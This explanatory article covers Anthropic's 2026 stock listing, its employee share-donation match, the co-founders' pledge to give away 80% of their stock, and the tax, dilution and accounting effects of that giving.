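# Anthropic's matching of employee share donations and its co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their stock

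## Anthropic's stock market listing and how shares are given to charity

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the AI model Claude. Seven people who had left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in January 2021. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public for the first time, at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

An unusually large part of that stock may go to charity. When employees donate shares, the company adds shares of its own (the employee match). The seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their stock (the co-founders' pledge). The company has also put shares equal to 5% of its stock into the Public Benefit Fund, an entity it owns and intends to use for public benefit spending. Nearly all of this giving is in stock, so any dollar figure for it depends on the share price on a particular day.

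### The company and its shareholders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh other interests as well as shareholders' returns. A company files a Form S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Delaware law requires the company to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and its charter's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

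None of the listed duties requires the company to give stock away. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company does most of the work for its mission inside the business, for example through safety research and discounts on Claude for nonprofits, and donated shares are in addition to that work.

Staff and founders hold much of their wealth in the company's stock mainly because young technology companies pay people partly in equity. This takes the form of stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, or restricted stock units, which turn into shares after a period of service. Anthropic's common stock had no public market until November 2026, so holders could not sell it on an exchange as its value rose. Fore (2026), writing in *Fortune* in August, reported that Anthropic had more than 2,500 employees and expected the listing to create unprecedented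 wealth for them. Fore also reported a worry among the company's leaders that AI workers were putting money ahead of the mission.

The founders' holdings are much larger. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found that the seven co-founders hold about 240 million shares each. Together they hold 1.69 billion shares, roughly 10% of the company. The listing turned little of this into cash. Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million shares in it. All seven co-founders appeared in the S-1 as possible sellers, but even if they had sold all of those shares, they would have given up only about 1.4% of their holdings.

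### What became public, and when

Both the match and the pledge predate October 2026. Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, already listed a match on donated equity among the benefits for new staff. The pledge was public by January 2026. NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* connects it with *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay on the risks of powerful AI that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, shared on 26 January. *Fortune* covered the pledge the next day in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026). Outsiders did not know how many shares were involved, what the written terms were, or what the cost to other shareholders would be.

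The first of those details came out on 4 October. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg reported for the technology news site The Information that financial figures Anthropic had shown to prospective investors included a large non-cash expense for charitable giving. This is a cost that a company records without spending cash, for example when it pays with its own stock.

On 18 October Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund. It committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval.

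The S-1 became public eight days later, on 26 October. It gave the exact number of shares in the Fund and each co-founder's holdings, but Anthropic had not yet filled in the share price. Anthropic attached the plan documents for the employee match as exhibits. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, used them to report that the company gives three shares for each share donated by longer-serving staff and one for each share donated by newer staff.

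On 18 November, Anthropic set the price at $83.00 a share, above the $70 to $78 range at which the banks had been marketing the stock (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November under the symbol ANT, and the sale closed the next day. By 22 November, nonprofits were already preparing to expand, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

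### How many shares there are, and what one is worth

Anthropic split its common stock 10-for-1 on 17 September 2026, so each share became ten shares, each worth a tenth as much. The split itself did not change the value of anyone's holdings. Multiplying earlier share counts by ten and dividing earlier share prices by ten makes them comparable with figures from after the split.

Anthropic's last private share price comes from its Series H funding round, in which investors paid $589.0095 a share for 77.6 million shares between May and June 2026. Each of those shares now converts into ten common shares, so the price was equivalent to $58.90 per common share. Lichtenberg calls this only a rough guide to the value of common stock, because the Series H investors bought preferred shares, which carry rights that common shares lack.

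The S-1 does not give a total share count, so Lichtenberg calculated one from the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares into the Fund and stated that these equal 5% of its fully diluted shares as of 30 June, which implies a total of about 16.9 billion. A fully diluted count includes all existing shares plus those that would exist if options, stock awards and convertible notes (loans that can turn into stock) became shares. Anthropic's count assumes that all the notes held by Amazon, one of its largest investors, convert.

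The estimate looks sound. Anthropic announced the Series H round at a valuation of $965 billion, which implies about 16.4 billion shares at $58.90 each. The two counts may differ in what they include, so a 3% gap is no cause for concern.

Anthropic then issued new shares in the listing. Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.10 billion shares to the public, including 147 million that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. It sold another 313 million privately, also at $83, to seven technology companies that include Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The two sales raised about $117.6 billion before fees. Adding the new shares to the mid-2026 count gives roughly 18.35 billion, excluding any issued to staff since June. At $83 each, they are worth $1.52 trillion, which agrees with the fully diluted valuation of about $1.5 trillion that Canelakes reports.

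Issuing new shares also reduces every existing holder's percentage of the company, which investors call dilution. The co-founders' 1.69 billion shares were 10% of the company based on the June share count and about 9.2% based on the count after the listing, before subtracting any shares the founders sold.

The price has moved a great deal in a short time:

| Date (2026) | Price per share | Compared with $83 |
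|---|---|---|
| May to June, Series H round, adjusted for the split | $58.90 | −29% |
| 18 November, listing price | $83.00 | – |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 | +7% |
| 23 November, close | $87.64 | +6% |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | +46% |

Between the dates in the last two rows, the stock fell below its listing price. According to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026), it closed under $83 as late as 25 November, then rose for six sessions in a row to nearly 50% above its lowest close. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on that exchange, on 21 December, and funds that track the index will have to buy the stock.

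MarketWatch puts Anthropic's market value on 3 December at $1.58 trillion. Dividing that by the share price of $121.04 gives about 13 billion shares, far fewer than the fully diluted total behind the earlier $1.5 trillion valuation. The difference is probably some mix of unexercised options, unvested awards and stock that does not trade on the exchange. On the fully diluted count, the 46% rise in the share price took Anthropic's value from $1.5 trillion to about $2.2 trillion.

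### Class A and Class N shares

Two classes of Anthropic stock carry a claim on the company's profits. Class A trades on Nasdaq and has one vote per share. Class N, held mostly by business partners, has the same economic rights but no vote, except where the law requires one. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reads the final prospectus as giving Amazon 14.6% and Google 13.4% of the outstanding stock after the listing, not counting the banks' extra shares, and lists both as Class N holders. The seven companies that bought privately in November also received Class N.

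Class N shares generally convert to Class A and gain a vote when their holder sells or transfers them to an unaffiliated third party. Class A shares do not convert. The class makes little difference to how much money a charity receives if it plans to sell the shares. It matters more if the charity keeps them, because the class determines whether the charity can vote.

That say would be small in any case, because Anthropic has other classes of stock that carry votes and no economic value. A single Class F share, which belongs to a company of the seven co-founders, has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Class T gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, the power to elect four of the seven directors. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E, which carries a vote on a few matters. The co-founders' majority comes from the Class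 F share, so they would keep that majority after giving away 80% of their ordinary stock.

### How a gift of stock works

Wealthy donors in the United States often give stock through a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity, which specialises in running such accounts. Giving this way takes three steps.

1. **Transfer.** The donor moves shares into the account. This is irrevocable: the shares now belong to the sponsoring charity, and the donor cannot take them back.
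2. **Deduction.** The donor takes the tax deduction at the time of the transfer, even though no food bank or research institute has received anything yet.
3. **Grant.** Later, the donor recommends charities, and the sponsoring charity pays them from the account.

Years can pass between the second step and the third because, as Canelakes notes, donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement. Newly listed stock adds a further delay, because limits on selling keep many holders from turning their shares into cash before 2027.

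Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has already made a gift of this kind. The S-1 lists him with 245 million shares, but Lichtenberg points out that 4.6 million of them are in donor-advised funds. Amodei no longer owns those shares but still votes them under proxy agreements with the funds. They were worth about $271 million at the Series H price, $382 million at the listing price and $557 million at the close on 3 December. If the sponsoring charity has kept the shares, the rise in their price has doubled the sum available for grants since the spring.

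The Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the shares it holds stay within the corporate group until the Fund spends or donates them.

Donors largely choose which causes their donor-advised funds support, which is why discussions of Anthropic's staff and their money often turn to effective altruism. This movement tries to direct money and work to where evidence and reasoning suggest they do the most good. Its followers have favoured global health, farmed animal welfare and reducing catastrophic risks, including those from advanced AI.

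## The employee match: who qualifies and how many shares the company adds

When employees donate stock, Anthropic adds shares of its own at a rate that depends mainly on when each person joined. For people hired in 2024 or earlier, the company adds three shares for every share donated, on gifts of up to half of the person's equity. For people hired since the start of 2025, it adds one share for every share donated, on gifts of up to a quarter of the person's equity. The seven co-founders do not qualify.

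Anthropic filed the plan document with its S-1 as Exhibit 10.7. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists donation matching among fourteen material contracts in the filing. The public knows the plan mostly from press accounts. Canelakes reported the two ratios from the document but not the limits, which come from Anthropic's job advertisements.

### The two sets of terms

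In the advertisements, the limit is a percentage of the employee's equity grant (the stock options or restricted stock units Anthropic awarded). Under that wording, someone who has sold part of a grant can still have up to the same number of donated shares matched. Employees may donate more than the limit, but the company does not match the excess.

| | Joined in 2024 or earlier | Joined in 2025 or later |
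|---|---|---|
| Shares the company adds per share donated | 3 | 1 |
| Largest gift the company will match | 50% of the grant | 25% of the grant |
| Most the company can add | 150% of the grant | 25% of the grant |
| Most that charity can receive in total | 200% of the grant | 50% of the grant |

Anthropic cut both the matching ratio and the limit on matched shares for newer employees. Together, these cuts mean that the most it can add for a newer employee is a sixth of what it can add for an earlier hire with the same grant.

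Anthropic does not match the shares its co-founders give under their own pledge, which keeps the programme much smaller. The co-founders hold 1.69 billion shares. If the older terms applied to them and they gave away half of those shares, Anthropic would owe charities another 2.5 billion shares, worth about $210 billion at the listing price and roughly three times the size of the Public Benefit Fund.

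The 3-to-1 match may depend on more than hire date. According to one account from outside the company, Anthropic kept it for people who both joined and pledged their stock while it was on offer. If so, someone who joined in 2023 but pledged nothing until 2026 might get the lower rate, or only a discretionary one. Canelakes mentions only "longer-tenured" and "newer" employees, which fits either reading.

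### What an employee can give, and to whom

Employees can donate only shares they own. This excludes stock units that have not yet vested, or turned into shares, and options they have not yet exercised by paying the fixed price. A promise to give half of a recent grant is therefore largely a promise to give shares that the employee will receive over several years.

Canelakes describes the company as matching pledged shares, and a pledge can come well before the gift. Canelakes does not report what happens to a pledge if the employee leaves before the shares vest, whether there is a deadline for completing it, or whether the employee can withdraw it. When an employee is deciding whether to change jobs, those terms could affect how much charities receive more than the match ratio does. If leaving ended the match, charities might lose 40,000 shares when an early employee left with 10,000 pledged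 shares still untransferred.

The recipients are charities with 501(c)(3) status, the US tax category that covers food banks, universities, churches and research institutes. The category excludes political campaigns and advocacy groups that spend most of their money on lobbying. One employee who pledged half of a grant has since written that the pledge may have been a mistake, because political giving could be worth more than the tax advantages and the match together.

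Employees don't have to choose an operating charity when they donate, because they can give through a donor-advised fund. Anthropic partners with providers of these funds, such as Daffy, according to the Associated Press. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, expects this generation of donors to move faster than earlier ones did, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

The Associated Press also reports that Anthropic makes its matching donations in Class N stock, which carries no general vote. Business partners hold most of that class, so charities are unusual holders. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the company set the listing price, left the S-1's description of the two classes essentially unchanged.

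A charity that keeps the matched stock has fewer votes than shares. If an early employee gives it 50,000 Class A shares and the company adds 150,000 Class N shares, the charity owns 200,000 shares and has 50,000 votes.

### How the terms changed

By 2022, Anthropic was advertising the 3-to-1 match on its job board, for up to half of a new employee's equity grant. The company was then about a year old, and there was no market for its stock. A match in stock cost it no cash and would have appealed to candidates who already planned to give money away.

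In early 2025, outsiders noticed that the company's careers page now offered a 1-to-1 match on up to a quarter of an employee's equity grant. Some asked whether the company had cut the rate for everyone or only for new staff, which could affect how much money charities might expect.

There is good evidence that earlier staff kept their terms. People following the programme reported in 2025 that the old rate still applied to early employees, and the plan document that Anthropic filed in October 2026 contains both ratios. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) also describes the 3-to-1 match as a programme for early hires.

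Anthropic does not appear to have given a reason for the cut, but the likely one is cost. The company was growing fast, and every 100 shares it granted to a new employee could require it to issue another 150 to charity under the old terms, compared with 25 under the new ones. It may also have needed the incentive less by 2025, when candidates had many other reasons to want Anthropic stock.

Few people outside the company foresaw how large the sums would become. A rough calculation from early 2025 was based on the $60 billion valuation then under discussion and the assumptions that founders and staff owned 30% of the company, that half of this had vested, and that a fifth of employees would give away a fifth of their stock over four years. The result was $90 million a year, or $360 million a year with a 3-to-1 match. Others thought even those rates of giving were optimistic. Anthropic's valuation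 at listing was 25 times the figure used in the calculation, and about half of the staff take part.

### An example with 100,000 shares

Suppose two employees each received 100,000 shares, counted after the September split. At the listing price of $83 a share, each holding is worth $8.3 million. One employee joined in 2023 and the other in 2025, and both donate the most the company will match.

| | Joined in 2023 | Joined in 2025 |
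|---|---|---|
| Employee gives | 50,000 shares ($4.15 million) | 25,000 shares ($2.08 million) |
| Company adds | 150,000 shares ($12.45 million) | 25,000 shares ($2.08 million) |
| Charity receives | 200,000 shares ($16.6 million) | 50,000 shares ($4.15 million) |
| Employee keeps, before tax | 50,000 shares ($4.15 million) | 75,000 shares ($6.23 million) |

The 2023 employee donates half of the original grant and keeps the other half. With the company's match, charity receives twice as many shares as the grant contained. The 2025 employee donates half as many shares as the 2023 employee, and charity receives a quarter as many.

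In practice, the two would rarely hold equal numbers of shares. Companies usually set equity grants in dollars, so someone who joined when the stock was cheap received many more shares for the same dollar amount. The gap between actual 2023 and 2025 hires in the same job is therefore probably much wider than the fourfold gap in the table.

At the 3 December closing price of $121.04, the 2023 employee's gift and match would have been worth $24.2 million, and the 2025 employee's would have been worth $6.1 million. The number of shares would not have changed, because Anthropic matches shares rather than dollars.

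The example leaves out the cost of obtaining the shares. Someone with unexercised options has to pay the exercise price, and often tax, before they can donate the shares. The exercise price is trivial for an early employee whose options cost well under a dollar each, but it can be a large part of the shares' value for someone whose options were granted later at a much higher valuation.

### The donor's tax position

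US tax law gives people who donate stock two benefits. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) explains most of the rules in Publication 526.

The donor's first benefit is paying no capital gains tax on the rise in the stock's value. If the 2023 employee's 50,000 donated shares cost almost nothing, selling them at $83 each would produce a gain of $4.15 million and a federal tax bill of about $990,000, at the top rate of 20% plus a 3.8% tax on investment income. State tax would be extra. If the employee donates the shares instead, nobody pays that tax, because the charity is exempt and can sell them for the full amount.

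The second benefit is an income tax deduction. For shares held for more than a year, the deduction equals their market value on the day of the gift. For shares held for a year or less, it generally cannot exceed what the donor paid for them plus any amount already taxed as wages.

The value of the first benefit depends on how the employee got the stock. An early employee who exercised options when the company was small has a very large untaxed gain. An employee paid in restricted stock units owes income tax on the shares' full value when they receive them, as they would on salary, and only a later rise in price counts as a capital gain. If they receive the shares at $83 and donate them at $83, the donation avoids no capital gains tax.

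#### Limits on the deduction

A donor who gives appreciated stock to a public charity, which includes the sponsor of a donor-advised fund, can deduct up to 30% of their adjusted gross income (roughly, total income before most deductions) each year. The donor can carry any excess forward for up to five years. For gifts to most private foundations, the limit is 20%.

Gifts of this size can easily exceed these limits. To deduct $4.15 million in a single year, the 2023 employee would need an income of $13.8 million. If the employee instead sold the other 50,000 shares that year and had no other income, they would have an income of $4.15 million and could deduct about $1.25 million. They could carry the remaining $2.9 million forward, but would need an average income of more than $1.9 million a year to deduct all of it over the next five years. Any deduction still unused after those five years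 expires.

An employee can avoid some of this by spreading the gift over several years, so that each part falls in a year with enough income. But the lock-up prevents many staff from selling or giving away most of their shares until spring 2027, the Associated Press reports, so their gifts of those shares will fall in the 2027 tax year or later. Unused deductions can be carried forward but not back, so anyone whose stock income peaked with the listing in 2026 will not be able to deduct a 2027 gift from that income.

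#### The rules from 2026

Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, donors who itemise can no longer deduct the first part of each year's giving, up to 0.5% of their income. The rule applies from the 2026 tax year. For a donor with an income of $4.15 million, the non-deductible part is about $21,000, which is small compared with a gift of millions.

The other change affects people in the top income tax bracket, 37%. A deduction used to save them 37 cents on the dollar, and it now saves at most 35. Many Anthropic donors will save less than that because of how their income is taxed. If most of a person's income for the year is long-term gains from selling stock, most of the deduction offsets income taxed at 20%, and it saves about 20 cents on the dollar or slightly less.

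#### What a matched gift costs the donor

The tax rules add to the incentive from the match. In the best case, the donor paid nothing for the shares and has enough highly taxed income to use the whole deduction at 35%. Selling $1.00 of stock would leave the donor about 76 cents after federal tax of 23.8%. Donating it instead saves 35 cents in tax through the deduction, so the donation costs the donor about 41 cents.

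For that 41 cents, a charity receives $4.00 if the donor is an early employee and $2.00 if the donor is a newer one. That is nearly $10 to charity for each dollar an early employee gives up and nearly $5 for each dollar a newer one gives up, compared with about $2.40 without the match. In this best case, the employee who regretted not keeping money for politics would need to think a political dollar almost ten times as useful as a charitable one to justify keeping the money. The less of the deduction an employee can use, the lower the ratio, but an early employee who could use none of it would still send charity about $5.25 for each dollar given up.

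Employees can deduct only the shares they donate themselves. The company donates the matching shares, so employees cannot deduct them and ordinarily have no taxable income from them. Pledged stock is not deductible until the donor transfers it.

The listing made donated shares easier to value. A donor who wants a deduction of more than $10,000 for stock in a private company needs a formal appraisal, but for shares that trade on Nasdaq, the market price on the day of the gift generally determines their value.

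### How many people take part

According to Olson, the company says roughly half of its employees participate in donation matching. The Associated Press puts the workforce at 5,300, which would mean about 2,650 participants. In August, Fore put the total workforce at "more than 2,500", but that figure was probably already out of date.

Half is a high participation rate for a programme that asks people to give away part of their main asset. Selection must explain some of this, since the company advertised the match to candidates when many of its early staff had a background in effective altruism. The match also gives people who would have donated anyway a reason to do it through the company. The participation rate alone doesn't show how much of this giving the match has caused.

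TechCrunch, a technology news site, estimated that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares at $95 a share (Canelakes reported both figures). At that price, the pledges come to about 242 million shares, or an average of about 91,000 shares ($8.7 million) per participant if current staff made all of them. The typical participant has surely pledged far less, because a few hundred early employees with very large holdings would pull the average up.

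If Anthropic matches every pledged share at either 3-to-1 or 1-to-1, the two totals imply that it adds $45 billion to $15 billion of pledges at the higher rate and $8 billion to $8 billion of pledges at the lower rate. On this estimate, people who joined by the end of 2024 account for about two-thirds of the pledged stock and 85% of the match.

Employees on the old terms are now a minority at Anthropic, which has hired most of its workforce since those terms closed to new staff almost two years ago. But the old terms still apply to most of the money. If all the pledges had come under the newer terms, the company would be adding $23 billion instead of $53 billion.

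### Compared with an ordinary matching scheme

Many large employers match their staff's donations. In a typical scheme, the employee gives cash to a charity and sends in the receipt, and the company gives the same amount in cash. The match is capped per person per year, usually at between a few hundred dollars and the low tens of thousands.

A matching scheme capped at $10,000 a year would take 1,245 years to contribute the $12.45 million that Anthropic adds for the 2023 employee in the example. For the 2025 employee, on the reduced terms, it would take more than 200 years to equal Anthropic's match.

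The difference in scale arises because Anthropic caps its match at a percentage of equity instead of a sum of money. A dollar cap would limit what the company could owe however rich its staff became, but Anthropic's cap limits only the number of shares, which have risen in value with the company. A match on 1,000 shares that looked modest in 2022 is a large gift today, though it would have been worth nothing if the company had failed.

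A dollar cap also lets a receptionist and a senior engineer each direct the same $10,000 of the employer's money. At Anthropic, the engineer's larger grant brings a larger match, and an early engineer is also matched at three times the rate. As a result, a fairly small group of long-serving and highly paid people has by far the most say over where the matched shares go. The ordinary scheme is better for charities in one respect, because it pays them in cash, usually within months, and the value does not change between the promise and the payment.

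## What the match costs other shareholders

Anthropic matches donations by issuing new shares rather than paying cash, so the cost falls on its existing shareholders. Matching the pledges employees made before 30 September 2026 will cost them about 3% of the company, or roughly $46 billion at the listing price of $83 a share. Anthropic's accounts for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 show only about $665 million of charitable contributions.

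### Why a gift of new shares is an expense

Anthropic could sell a new share to an investor for $83 and donate the money. Giving the charity the share itself has much the same effect on everyone involved, so accounting rules treat the two as the same cost. The company records the fair value of the donated stock as an expense, which reduces its profit by that amount. It also records an equal increase in issued stock, so its total equity (assets minus debts) doesn't change. It has as much cash as before, but more shares now have a claim on the same business.

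Suppose a company is worth $10,000 and has 100 shares, each worth $100. It gives three new shares to a charity. The company is still worth $10,000, but there are now 103 shares, each worth about $97. Someone with ten shares has gone from owning 10% of the company to owning about 9.7%, a loss of about $29.

If the company had sold those three shares for $100 each, the same person's percentage would have fallen just as much, but the company would have gained $300 in cash and each share would still be worth $100. The match therefore costs shareholders more than selling the same number of shares would. Anthropic received $117.6 billion for the about 1.4 billion new shares it issued in November, but it will receive nothing for the shares it adds to employees' donations.

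Because Anthropic matches shares rather than dollars, the charge grows with the share price. A match of 150,000 shares was worth $8.8 million at the Series H price, $12.5 million at the listing price and $18.2 million at the close on 3 December. A rise in the share price therefore lowers the company's reported profit, even if employees give no more shares than the year before.

### The charges so far

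Anthropic's charitable contributions came to $540 million in 2025 and about $125 million in the first quarter of 2026. The non-cash charge that Weinberg reported in October, for a period given as October 2025 to March 2026, was more than $660 million.

The first two figures add up to about $665 million, so the amounts agree, but the dates are harder to reconcile. Either nearly all of the 2025 charge fell in the last three months of that year, or the six-month period is wrong and the $660 million probably covers the whole 15 months from January 2025.

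The 15-month reading seems more likely than the six-month one, though the totals alone aren't enough to be sure. The six-month reading leaves only about $5 million for the first nine months of 2025, at a company that had been offering a 3-to-1 match since 2022. The charge would then have been about $535 million in the last quarter of 2025 and $125 million in the next. Spread over 15 months, the same money averages $133 million a quarter, which is close to the figure for early 2026. Still, a large charge at the end of 2025 would not be strange, because many American donors give in December to get that year's deduction, and Anthropic's stock was worth far more by then than in January. Projected forward, the six-month reading implies a cost of about $1.3 billion a year, and the 15-month reading about $530 million.

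Weinberg compared the charge with $79.9 million at BlackRock, the asset manager, a figure from Calcbench, which compiles data from company accounts. Anthropic's charge was more than eight times as large, although BlackRock is a much older company with steady profits. BlackRock has given more in other years. In early 2020 it recorded a $589 million expense for donating its stake in PennyMac, a mortgage company. That was a single gift of another company's shares, whereas Anthropic is issuing its own shares and still has many pledges to match.

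### How much of the company the match gives away

At $95 a share, TechCrunch's estimates of $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion in matching stock come to about 242 million pledged shares and 558 million matching shares. The matching shares equal 3.3% of the 16.9 billion fully diluted shares in mid-2026.

One of the two estimates is better supported than the other. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports that TechCrunch started from the S-1, which says the company had set aside over 550 million shares for pledges that employees made before 30 September. At $95 each, 550 million shares are worth about $52 billion, so the $53 billion estimate is close to the company's own count multiplied by a share price.

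The $23 billion in employee pledges is less certain because it depends on the average match ratio. TechCrunch's totals imply a ratio of 2.3, which would mean that about 65% of the pledged shares carry the 3-to-1 match, but that ratio may reflect an assumption TechCrunch made about the mix of older and newer staff. If every pledge carried the 3-to-1 match, the 558 million matching shares would correspond to 186 million pledged shares, worth $17.7 billion at $95 each. If every pledge carried the lower 1-to-1 match, employees would have pledged $53 billion.

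Other shareholders need not worry much about that range, because their cost depends on the matching shares alone. In dollars it moves with the stock, as Canelakes points out for Anthropic's giving as a whole, but as a percentage of the company it barely changes:

| Share price | Employee pledges (242 million shares) | Company match (558 million shares) |
|---|---|---|
| $58.90 (Series H) | $14.3 billion | $32.9 billion |
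| $83.00 (listing) | $20.1 billion | $46.3 billion |
| $95.00 (TechCrunch's estimate) | $23.0 billion | $53.0 billion |
| $121.04 (3 December) | $29.3 billion | $67.5 billion |

Only the last column is a cost to other shareholders. The pledged shares already exist, and a donation just changes who owns them.

The listing spread the cost over more shares. Adding the 558 million reserved shares to the roughly 18.35 billion fully diluted shares after the sale would reduce each holder's percentage by just under 3%. That is about $295 for someone with $10,000 of Anthropic stock, and about $4 billion for the seven co-founders at the listing price. This assumes the fully diluted count excludes the reserved shares. If it includes them, the cost is about the same, but the count already reflects it.

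People who bought in November have probably lost less than these figures suggest. The reserve was in the S-1, so they could allow for it when deciding what to pay. The loss fell mostly on those who owned stock when Anthropic made its promises, including the founders, early investors and employees. The Public Benefit Fund will dilute all of them further if it gives away the stock it holds.

The match dilutes other shareholders' economic stake more than their voting power, at least until charities sell their Class N shares and the shares convert to voting stock. Those sales could also lower the share price for a while. The match involves about half as many shares as the 1.127 billion that Anthropic and its selling shareholders sold in the public offering.

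The 558 million shares cover only pledges made before 30 September, and the total could grow because Anthropic still offers a match to new employees. On the current terms, the match could increase the number of shares Anthropic issues to pay new employees by up to a quarter. The actual increase will be smaller, because only about half of the staff take part and not all of them pledge the maximum.

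### The charges still to come

At the listing price, the matching shares Anthropic has reserved are worth about 70 times the contributions it recorded from January 2025 to March 2026. Timing probably explains the gap. Under US accounting rules, a company records an unconditional promise to a charity when it makes the promise, but a conditional one only once the condition is met. The match looks conditional, since Anthropic owes the charity nothing until an employee donates shares.

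If Anthropic accounts for the match this way, the charge for each gift will depend on the share price when the employee donates, even if the pledge dates from 2022. Many employees can't transfer most of their stock before spring 2027, so Anthropic could record a large part of the $46 billion within a few quarters of that date. If employees donated a quarter of the pledged shares in one three-month period at $83 a share, Anthropic would record a charge of $11.6 billion, compared with revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

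The charges will be much smaller if Anthropic treats pledges as unconditional, because it would then have recorded many of them years ago, when the stock was cheap. The dilution would be the same either way.

### Adjusted operating profit

Operating profit is a company's revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and changes in the value of its financing. Many technology companies also publish an adjusted version that leaves out certain costs, usually the largest non-cash ones. Anthropic's adjusted figure leaves out its charge for donated stock. Forecasts also used adjusted figures. A table by the trade publication R&D World put the company's second-quarter adjusted operating profit at $559 million, excluding stock-based pay. Subtracting the first-quarter charge for charitable contributions would have reduced that profit by more than a fifth.

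The choice of measure makes a great difference to how the third quarter of 2026 looks:

| Measure, third quarter of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Adjusted operating profit | about $1.8 billion |
| Operating loss | $567 million |
| Net loss | $23.3 billion |

The first line is calculated from figures in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), which gives preliminary revenue of $16.8 billion and cites Bloomberg for an adjusted margin of 11%. The operating loss comes from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), and the net loss from the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

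Adjusted and reported operating results differ by about $2.4 billion. The difference includes stock-based pay and anything else Anthropic leaves out of the adjusted figure, so the charge for matched shares in the quarter was probably well below that. In *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, Azhar (2026) had expected a marginal loss because of payments to the company's "foundation". Rijo instead attributes the loss to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity. Both may have contributed. The operating loss was only $567 million, so a charge as large as the one for 2025 would be enough to turn a break-even quarter into a losing one.

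#### The objection to leaving the charge out

Critics of adjusted profit say that it lets a company ignore a cost it expects to have every year. Warren Buffett has long made this argument about stock-based pay, which he considers an expense. Excluding the match from adjusted profit is open to the same criticism. Anthropic has offered the match since at least 2022, advertises it to job applicants and has reserved more than 550 million shares for it. A company that gave employees cash to donate would have to deduct the cost.

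Anthropic's profit figures drew complaints before the size of the charge was public. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, accused the company of feeding the press stories about profitability based on "accounting methods they won’t define". The public filing resolves part of that complaint, because the Securities and Exchange Commission requires a company that publishes an adjusted figure to show how it differs from the standard one. The commission's staff also warn that leaving out normal, recurring cash costs can mislead investors, but donated stock is not a cash cost, so the warning leaves room to exclude it.

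#### The case for leaving it out

The charge uses no cash, so it is a poor measure of whether Anthropic can pay its bills. The company has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within a year, according to the Associated Press. Donating new shares does not reduce the money available for those commitments. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion.

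The charge also depends on the share price and on when employees choose to donate, which have little to do with how the business performed in a given quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) described slowing growth and rising costs, a trend that an $11.6 billion charge for donated stock would have made much harder to see.

Anthropic's net loss is a more extreme example of a figure dominated by a non-cash item. The company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but the Associated Press reports that $94 billion of this was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements. Mowshowitz attributes the similar loss in the first half to a rising share price, which made the company's convertible notes more expensive on paper. This does little to justify excluding the match, because operating profit already leaves out the adjustment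 for the notes and investors don't need a further adjusted figure to remove it.

On balance, excluding the match from adjusted profit is reasonable for comparing quarters but poor for valuing a share. Investors who use adjusted profit can still account for existing pledges by dividing it by a share count that includes the reserved stock. If they also leave out the reserved shares, they ignore the match entirely. Future pledges need a separate allowance because nobody has reserved shares for them yet.

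### What shareholders may get in return

Recruitment is the most obvious benefit. The match is worth most to people who already want to give money away, and Anthropic may prefer to hire them because they are more likely to care about its mission. The match is an expensive way to attract anyone else. If an employee values a dollar given to charity as much as 30 cents for themselves, a 3-to-1 match costs other shareholders $3 for each dollar donated but is worth 90 cents to the employee.

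There is little public evidence on how many people joined or stayed because of the match. Anthropic's history suggests that the 3-to-1 rate was not essential for hiring, since the company cut it for new staff and then hired most of its present workforce. Employees who still have unvested shares to donate have a reason to stay, but those shares would give them a reason to stay even without the match.

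At the listing price, the shares reserved for the match average about $17 million per participating employee. No company would knowingly offer that much as a hiring incentive on top of normal pay, but Anthropic made many of the promises when its stock was worth a small fraction of the listing price. The 150,000 shares it might add for one early employee would have been worth less than $1 million in early 2025. The match costs shareholders so much because the company has done so well, and most of them have gained far more from the rise in the stock than they will lose to the match.

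Shareholders may also get a tax benefit. A corporation can generally deduct gifts of its own stock at market value, but only up to 10% of its taxable income in a year. Since 2026, it can deduct only the part of its giving above 1% of that income. It can carry unused deductions forward for five years. For a company close to breaking even, with tens of billions of dollars in gifts ahead of it, much of the deduction could expire unused.

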